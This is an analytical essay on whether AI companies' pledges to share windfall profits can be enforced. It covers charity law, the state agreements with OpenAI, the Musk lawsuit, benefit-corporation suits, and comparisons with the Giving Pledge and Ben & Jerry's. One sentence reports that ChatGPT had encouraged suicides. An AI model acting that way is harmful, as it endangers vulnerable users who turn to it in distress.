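A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose and put that purpose ahead of their own interests. OpenAI pledged as a nonprofit that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. If the directors of such a charity sell its property too cheaply, a court can block the sale, order people to return what they took, or remove the directors.

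A state attorney general usually has to bring the case. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to help, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". An official elected in a state of about a million people therefore represents everyone in the world in court. California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI's nonprofit does.

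The law concentrates the power to sue in the attorney general because a charity for the public has no individual owner. If everyone who might benefit could sue, a charity could spend its money fighting lawsuits from thousands of people who disagreed about how to run it. But an attorney general can decide not to act, and the public then has little recourse except the next election.

Donors usually can't sue either, because a completed gift no longer belongs to them. In the 1980s, the Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport money for scholarships in medical fields, and the university later closed its nursing school. Connecticut's highest court ruled in 1997 that the foundation couldn't sue, since it hadn't reserved that right when it made the gift. An Anthropic employee who gives shares to a charity is probably in the same position unless the gift agreement reserves the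 right to sue.

Citizens can ask an attorney general to sue on their behalf. A group of California nonprofits did this in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*. They asked the state to investigate OpenAI, halt the restructuring and ensure that the charitable assets went to independent nonprofits. OpenAI (2025) replied to the attorney general that it was complying with the law and would continue to. The attorney general negotiated with the company instead of suing.

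None of this helps with Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund while Anthropic owns it. Anthropic probably didn't turn the shares into charitable property by announcing what they were for. A court would look for a clear intention to accept binding duties over the shares, and Anthropic chose a structure that leaves its options open.

### What California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI

By October 2025, OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed on about 20 conditions for the company's recapitalization. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general set out similar terms in a statement that the office wouldn't object to the recapitalization.

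The conditions on control are fairly strong. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that could vote on directors. These rights come from a special class of stock, which the Foundation's board can choose to give up. The Foundation would have to give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken those rights. The attorney general would then have time to go to court, but would not have an automatic veto.

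Other shareholders have some power too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any year. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against removing a director, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favor.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of an AI model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least one other Foundation director wasn't on the company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board in September 2026, about a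 month before the deadline. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The California agreement contains much less about money. It relies on a statement that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The company must also give the Foundation the staff time, research and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge. But the agreement doesn't restore the cap on investors' returns, require the Foundation to give away a minimum amount or mention the Foundation's $25 billion commitment. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Delaware's published list of conditions has no payout requirement either.

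The attorney general represents all of humanity but also answers to California voters, and the agreement protects some benefits for Californians more precisely than it protects anyone's share of a windfall. OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in the state, subject to the boards' legal duties, and to give notice before moving either one. The agreement's introduction also mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy.

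The California agreement has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone. The San Francisco Superior Court would settle any dispute. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major changes, and senior company staff must be available to meet state officials every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

But the attorney general and OpenAI could agree to end or rewrite the deal without asking anyone else. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks OpenAI might ask for changes if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

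### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its founding promises by suing in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business that enriched them. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, his lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

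Musk's claims at trial included unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else, and breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone hands over property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts a duty to use it that way. If Musk's donations had created one, he could argue that he was more than an ordinary donor who disliked what happened later.

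The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars from the defendants, including Microsoft. He also wanted Altman removed from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. OpenAI replied that the donations came without conditions. Its lawyers argued that the donations weren't specific enough to create a trust, and pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

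The jury did not decide those arguments. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers didn't have to follow the advisory verdict, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

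The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) confirms that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. The result therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI kept its founding promises, whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, or whether the nonprofit got a fair price for its claim on excess profits.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal will be hard to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn a finding about what someone knew and when. Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

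Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for windfall pledges. A company might weaken its pledge in 2027, long before there is any windfall to share. The intended beneficiaries might not notice any loss until 2040, and by then their right to sue could have expired. The yearly increases in Microsoft's cap, for example, were an early change that would have become expensive only much later.

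A windfall clause could reduce this risk by setting a longer deadline to sue. Delaware normally allows three years to sue over a broken contract, but the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 can extend that to as much as 20 years. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over charitable assets, far longer than Musk had. The state's decision not to object to the recapitalization didn't settle other people's lawsuits, and the California agreement specifically preserves rights in other litigation. One of Musk's lawyers said the attorneys general couldn't "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

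### What shareholders of a public benefit corporation can do

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. In *Emergency pod*, a podcast interview about OpenAI's plans, the litigator Tyler Whitmer warned that this meant replacing attorneys general with "shareholders who may or may not have any power".

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must consider the people the company affects when they balance profit and purpose, but they owe no duty to those people or to anyone else who is supposed to benefit. So a worker who loses her job to Claude can't sue Anthropic's directors for ignoring her interests.

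A stock-market listing makes it much easier for shareholders to sue to enforce the balancing duty. To sue, they need at least 2% of the company's shares between them. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake would cost about $17 billion, so only a few investors could qualify alone. A shareholder in Anthropic needs only about 24,000 shares to reach $2 million at the November offer price.

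A lawsuit would still be very hard to win, because directors have met their legal duty if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't automatically count as a conflict.

Suppose Anthropic's value rises by half and its board decides not to add the next 2% of shares to the Public Benefit Fund. The directors could say they needed the stock to pay researchers or raise money for computing power. A judge would have to accept that explanation if a sensible person could agree with it, even if the judge thought the Fund was a better use of the shares. The directors also wouldn't be breaking the pledge, since the additions are at the board's discretion.

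If a shareholder won, the court might order the directors to reverse the decision or make it again properly. It would be less likely to make them pay damages, because the law limits when a failure to balance these interests counts as disloyalty or bad faith. A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must also usually have owned stock when the disputed decision was made, so a campaign group couldn't buy $2 million of shares after reading about a broken pledge and then sue over it.

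Most shareholders have little reason to bring such a case, since winning could reduce the value of their own stock. Charities are an exception. Anthropic's employees have promised them large amounts of stock, and a charity that kept $2 million of it might care more about the company's public purpose than about a small fall in the share price. These donations could therefore create potential plaintiffs with a reason to monitor the rest of Anthropic's giving.

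The routes lead to quite different results for the four main kinds of pledge:

| Pledge | Who could sue | What they would have to show | What a court might order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed windfall clause | The distributor, or an attorney general if the distributor is a charity that fails to act | A binding contract and an unpaid sum | Payment of the sum |
| Return cap owed to a nonprofit | The nonprofit or an attorney general | That investors received too much, or that the nonprofit's directors gave up its claim improperly | Repayment, or a halt to the change |
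| Fund owned by the company | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A decision that no sensible director would approve | A new or reversed decision |
| Statement in an essay | Usually nobody | A definite promise that someone reasonably relied on | Perhaps compensation for losses caused by relying on it |

Even the windfall clause would be hard to enforce against a company as rich as its drafters imagined. Larch could appeal for years, and the distributor might run out of money before it collected any. A clause could require Larch to pay the distributor's legal costs in advance, or to place some of its shares with an independent trustee. If Larch missed a payment, the trustee would release the shares to the distributor without waiting for a lawsuit to end.

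### The AI Now report and its levers

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI in the public interest, published Maroussia Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Lévesque compares the legal structures of OpenAI and Anthropic with that of Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. All three developers say they want to benefit humanity.

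Lévesque concludes that the companies behave similarly when money and mission conflict, which suggests that these structures don't make a large difference. In her view, the companies all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" because the cost of building AI forces them to keep raising money. She expects stock-market listings to further weaken the incentive to put the mission first.

OpenAI's removal of the return cap supports her conclusion, since a nonprofit was in charge at the time. But comparing three companies in the same expensive race can't isolate the effect of structure. OpenAI's nonprofit origins also helped preserve the Foundation's control by giving two attorneys general the power to demand concessions, which they wouldn't have had over an ordinary corporation like Alphabet.

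In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report, Lévesque (2026) wants advocates to use the legal tools they have, pointing to shareholder activism and the stricter duties that securities law places on listed companies. Both tools now apply to Anthropic. OpenAI hasn't listed yet, so they would be more useful there after it goes public.

Securities law is useful mainly against false statements, so it can do less to enforce a pledge when the company is candid about how weak the pledge is. If Anthropic told investors that the Fund had given $5 billion to hospitals when it had given nothing, shareholders who lost money when the truth came out might have a case. Any damages would go to them rather than to the hospitals. Anthropic's prospectus describes its pledges as voluntary and revocable, so a founder who withdrew one wouldn't make that description false.

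Shareholder activism has a different limit at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the general vote. Investors can ask awkward questions at the annual meeting or propose a vote on when the Fund will start giving money away, but the founders can defeat any such proposal on their own. Activists would have to rely on embarrassing the company, which may still have some effect because Anthropic has worked hard for its reputation. They would have better prospects if they persuaded the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

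### How much protection state oversight provides

The opposing view is that charity law already protects OpenAI's mission, because a nonprofit controls the company and two states supervise the nonprofit. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill gave a qualified version of this view when she told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have.

Critics of the restructuring partly agree. Not For Private Gain said the final terms might lead to more supervision in practice than there was before. Previously, an attorney general would have had to show that directors had breached broad duties to the mission. OpenAI has now made specific promises that officials can check, such as publishing yearly reports and keeping the safety committee inside the nonprofit. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the agreement is meant to give that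 committee a "pretty active role".

Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI takes the attorneys general seriously. In September 2025 they sent its board an angry letter about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. The day before the recapitalization closed, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In Obsolete's view, these measures and private talks had helped persuade the two officials not to challenge the deal. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the changes, but it clearly needed the states' cooperation.

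That need was greatest before the deal closed, when an attorney general who objected could have held up billions of dollars in investment. A judge would probably hesitate to undo the deal now, because that would take rights away from investors who have since bought ordinary shares. The states can still enforce their conditions, but they have lost much of their power to bargain for new ones.

Aprill herself sees two weaknesses. OpenAI has to publish little, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how well its board is doing. She also worries about the overlap between the two boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". When OpenAI first agreed to keep nonprofit control in 2025, she similarly told Axios that good rules still depend on "the board doing its duty" (*OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure*, 2025). In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill,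 Chan Loui and Horwitz call it imperative that some government authority stay alert.

Fried is more skeptical. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), he and Idan Reiter examine companies where people with no stake in the profits can overrule investors. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's current directors are no more constrained than the board that fired Altman in 2023. Employees and investors forced that board to reverse its decision within days, although the board had the legal right to fire him. His example suggests that a nonprofit board might struggle to insist on a costly pledge that the company's staff and investors were united against.

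State oversight protects OpenAI's stated mission much more than it protects the public's share of a windfall. If the company's board tried to take away the Foundation's right to appoint directors, an attorney general could point to the exact promise it had broken. But if the Foundation spent only $1 billion of the $25 billion it has announced, the attorney general would have to argue that the Foundation's directors were neglecting their charitable purpose. They could reply that the Foundation serves humanity by keeping a large stake in OpenAI and the influence that comes with it.

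## How similar voluntary promises have been kept

Since outsiders could rarely force a company to share a windfall, much depends on whether companies keep such promises voluntarily. No company has yet had a windfall to share, so the evidence must come from similar promises. Billionaires have promised to give away their fortunes, and AI companies have made safety promises to governments. A few companies have also put a charity or an independent board in charge of protecting a purpose other than profit.

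### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. It is the closest match for the Anthropic co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity, because both are personal, public and not legally binding. The Pledge's administrators don't track how much each signer has given.

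Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, tried to find out from foundations' tax returns, press reports and donors' own announcements. They work for the Institute for Policy Studies, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) describes as a progressive think tank. They concentrated on the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year, and measured how much each had given with a simple formula:

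Share given = charitable gifts ÷ (current wealth + charitable gifts)

Of the 57 signers, 32 were alive and still billionaires in 2025. They had given away 17.8% of their wealth on average. Only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. But the calculation leaves out seven signers who were no longer billionaires, largely because they had given so much away. Some of them may also have given more than half.

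The formula also penalizes early giving. Suppose a woman with $2 billion gives away half of it on the day she signs. If her remaining $1 billion grows to $3 billion, her score falls from 50% to 25%, although she kept her promise at once. Growth like this was common, since the 32 households' combined wealth rose by 283% between 2010 and 2025. Buffett has given away more than $60 billion, but Fortune (2026) reports that Forbes counts this as only 30% of his wealth. By the same count, George Soros, who never signed the Pledge, has given away 76%.

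Still, the signers promised half of their wealth, and fast growth makes that harder. If a signer gave away 5% of her fortune every year and it still grew as quickly as the group's did, she would have given about 31% after 15 years and would never reach 40%. AI founders' fortunes may grow much faster than that, so the founders could fall further behind every year without ever deciding to break their promise.

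No living signer can have broken the Pledge yet, because it allows them to give in their wills. Gates, for example, announced in May 2025 that he would give 99% of his Microsoft stock to his foundation over the next 20 years.

The Giving Pledge signers who have died are a better test. Collins and colleagues found that 8 of the 22 Americans in this group gave away at least half their wealth, including gifts from their estates. The average across all 22 was 43%. Only one, Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire fortune of $8 billion while he was alive.

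These figures are rough. The researchers count 13 of the dead signers as falling short, which leaves one unaccounted for, and some estates hadn't been settled. They also report a larger combined fortune for 14 of the dead signers than for all 22. But even if the missing signer kept the promise, the success rate so far would be only 41%.

Much of the money hasn't reached working charities yet. The founding signers have given about $206 billion, of which roughly $164 billion went to private foundations, mostly ones they or their families control. At least another $5 billion went to donor-advised funds, and the true amount is probably higher because these funds don't have to name their donors.

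Collins and colleagues object that donors get their tax deductions long before anyone benefits. But donors can't take the money back from a foundation, and the living founding signers' foundations paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023, well above the legal minimum of 5%.

If Anthropic's co-founders behave like these signers, they will give away very large sums, but many will give less than they promised and later than the public expects.

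### AI companies' promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine others had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labeling AI-generated images.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

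The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed a year after the first group, so it had less time to keep its promises.

The companies did best on labeling AI-generated audio and images, where they averaged 92%. Half of them got full marks because they don't make models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. All 16 companies also published what their models could do, which helps to sell the models.

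The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. They also did poorly at rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company broke it, since companies have good reason to be secretive about security. The scoring was generous in other places. For example, Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

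The results suggest that companies keep promises best when doing so also helps their business. That is a bad sign for windfall pledges, because giving away a large share of profits would cost a company far more than it would gain in goodwill. But the comparison is limited, since none of the 30 questions was about whether a company had given away a particular sum.

More recent assessments have looked mainly at what companies promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their models. Keeping this promise only requires publishing a document, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 hadn't done so.

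*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 companies that had published such frameworks. It calculated that a company using the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median. It also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

Companies can rewrite these promises too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI companies set their own safety standards, judge whether they have met them, and revise them alone. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) cite a Wall Street Journal report of one such revision. Anthropic used to pause work on a model that might be dangerous, but in February 2026 it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a model that was as good or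 better. Pausing had become a greater disadvantage because rivals were catching up.

### xAI gives up its public benefit status

Elon Musk set up his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to the one OpenAI and Anthropic use. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report.

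xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, the change became widely known only the following year, when CNBC reported it. The evidence was in records filed with Nevada's secretary of state.

xAI hadn't promised anyone money, so nobody lost a payment. But the case is a warning about relying on a company's legal form when no outsider has to approve a change. OpenAI would find it harder to do the same, because the OpenAI Foundation would have to agree.

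### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Some companies try to protect a promise by giving power to people whom investors can't easily remove. Fried and Reiter call these people "self-appointed mission guardians" because they or their predecessors choose who serves. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where such guardians could override investors for a mission that conflicted sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

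When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board with nine independent directors who would choose their own successors. The board would protect the brand and its social mission and direct Ben & Jerry's charitable giving. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control the finances.

The arrangement worked without open conflict for about 20 years. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont in 2008. Unilever had agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep giving to charity for at least ten years, and the donations continued long after that. By 2025 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation was receiving about $5 million a year.

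In 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided that selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory conflicted with the company's values, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it wouldn't renew its Israeli partner's license. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell securities of Unilever, its parent company. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, although Unilever had also announced disappointing results. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory.

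Fried and Reiter say the board caused "double trouble", because it hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what it wanted. They say the same of the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back. Most of those directors lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers later left.

They infer from these cases that guardians can do too much as well as too little. They expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors can't remove, and advise regulators not to count on companies doing so. One company's guardians may achieve little anyway, because rivals can take over any profitable project the guardians reject. Gioino adds that two former OpenAI leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, didn't adopt such a structure at the companies they founded.

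Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's arrangement less risky for investors because a large enough majority of them could remove its guardians. But this power also makes the guardians less able to insist that the company keep a promise investors dislike.

Two failures are too few to show that guardians usually fail, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge in their paper. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.

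The Ben & Jerry's case can also be read as a parent company escaping a promise once it became burdensome. Unilever stopped funding the foundation in June 2025, saying the trustees were resisting oversight. It then moved Ben & Jerry's into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed term limits that removed the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

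The most important difference for windfall pledges is that the guardians were protecting a "social mission." That term is open to interpretation, so the board and Unilever could disagree in good faith about what it required. A charity that is owed 10% of a company's profits has much less to argue about, and it wants the company to make more money. Fried and Reiter's warning therefore applies more to boards that can stop an AI model's release than to charities that only collect a share of the profits.

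### Charities that have controlled companies for decades

In 1918 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave his shares in his company to a trust for a school he had founded for orphans. The trust still controls the Hershey Company, with about 80% of the votes.

In 2002, the trustees tried to give up the trust's control by selling the company, so that the school wouldn't depend on a single business. The share price jumped, but local people feared for their jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained a court order against the sale. The trustees gave up. In a 2008 paper that Fried and Reiter cite, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including some of the trust's own.

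The proceeds of the sale would have gone to the trust, so the school would have kept its money either way, and the attorney general's action protected the town more than the children.

Hershey's gift has lasted partly because he gave the shares away, so no later executive could decide to keep them. The trust also doesn't have to fight the company's other shareholders to fund the school, because the school benefits from the same profits they do.

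The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk has a similar arrangement. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the company's directors, and its control makes a hostile takeover almost impossible. The foundation pays for medical research and humanitarian work, so it needs the company to keep earning money.

A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares in the German engineering group Bosch but has no control over the company, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. This means the people who run Bosch can't claim most of its profits. Bosch also has no outside investors who might demand a larger share.

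The OpenAI Foundation is the closest match in AI to the foundations behind Hershey and Novo Nordisk, since it owns shares in OpenAI and appoints the company's directors. Fried and Reiter warn investors not to take comfort from those two examples, because OpenAI's mission may require it to sacrifice profits. That is a smaller worry for people who mainly want the Foundation's money to reach the public. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is much less like these foundations, because Anthropic still owns it.

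### What separates kept promises from abandoned ones

The cases differ most in whether the people who made the promise could later get out of it:

| Promise | Could they get out of it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hershey's gift to his school | No, he had given the shares away | The trust still controls the company |
| Ben & Jerry's donations | Not for the first ten years | They continued until 2025, when Unilever stopped them |
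| OpenAI's return cap | Yes, with the consent of investors and a charity run by largely the same people as the company | OpenAI removed it in 2025 |
| The Giving Pledge | Yes | 8 of the 22 American signers who had died gave at least half |
| AI companies' White House commitments | Yes | Companies averaged 53% on public evidence |
| xAI's public benefit status | Yes, no outsider had to agree | xAI gave it up within about a year |

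Transferring the assets early seems to help most, because nobody then has to make the same sacrifice again when the sum is much larger. If the assets can't be transferred yet, the next best protection is an outsider who has to approve any change to the promise and has a reason to refuse.

Companies are also more likely to keep promises that cost them little. Unilever kept donating for about 15 years longer than it had promised, but its donations were tiny compared with its profits. AI companies, too, did best on commitments that suited their business. A company that has kept a promise only while it was cheap may not keep it when a windfall makes it expensive.

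Promises are also easier to abandon when nobody monitors them. xAI's change of status went largely unnoticed until the next year, and outsiders still can't tell how much some Giving Pledge signers have given.

These conclusions rest on a handful of cases that were not chosen at random. Ben & Jerry's is well known because its dispute was so public, and Hershey because its trust has lasted so long. A charity that quietly sold its company in the 1950s is much less likely to appear in a study. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any single feature.

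None of these promises was as large as a windfall pledge could be, either. Collins and colleagues estimated that the Giving Pledge's living founding signers who were still billionaires would together have to give another $367 billion to reach half their wealth. Under the windfall clause, a company with annual profits equal to 2% of world output would owe about two thirds of that amount every year.
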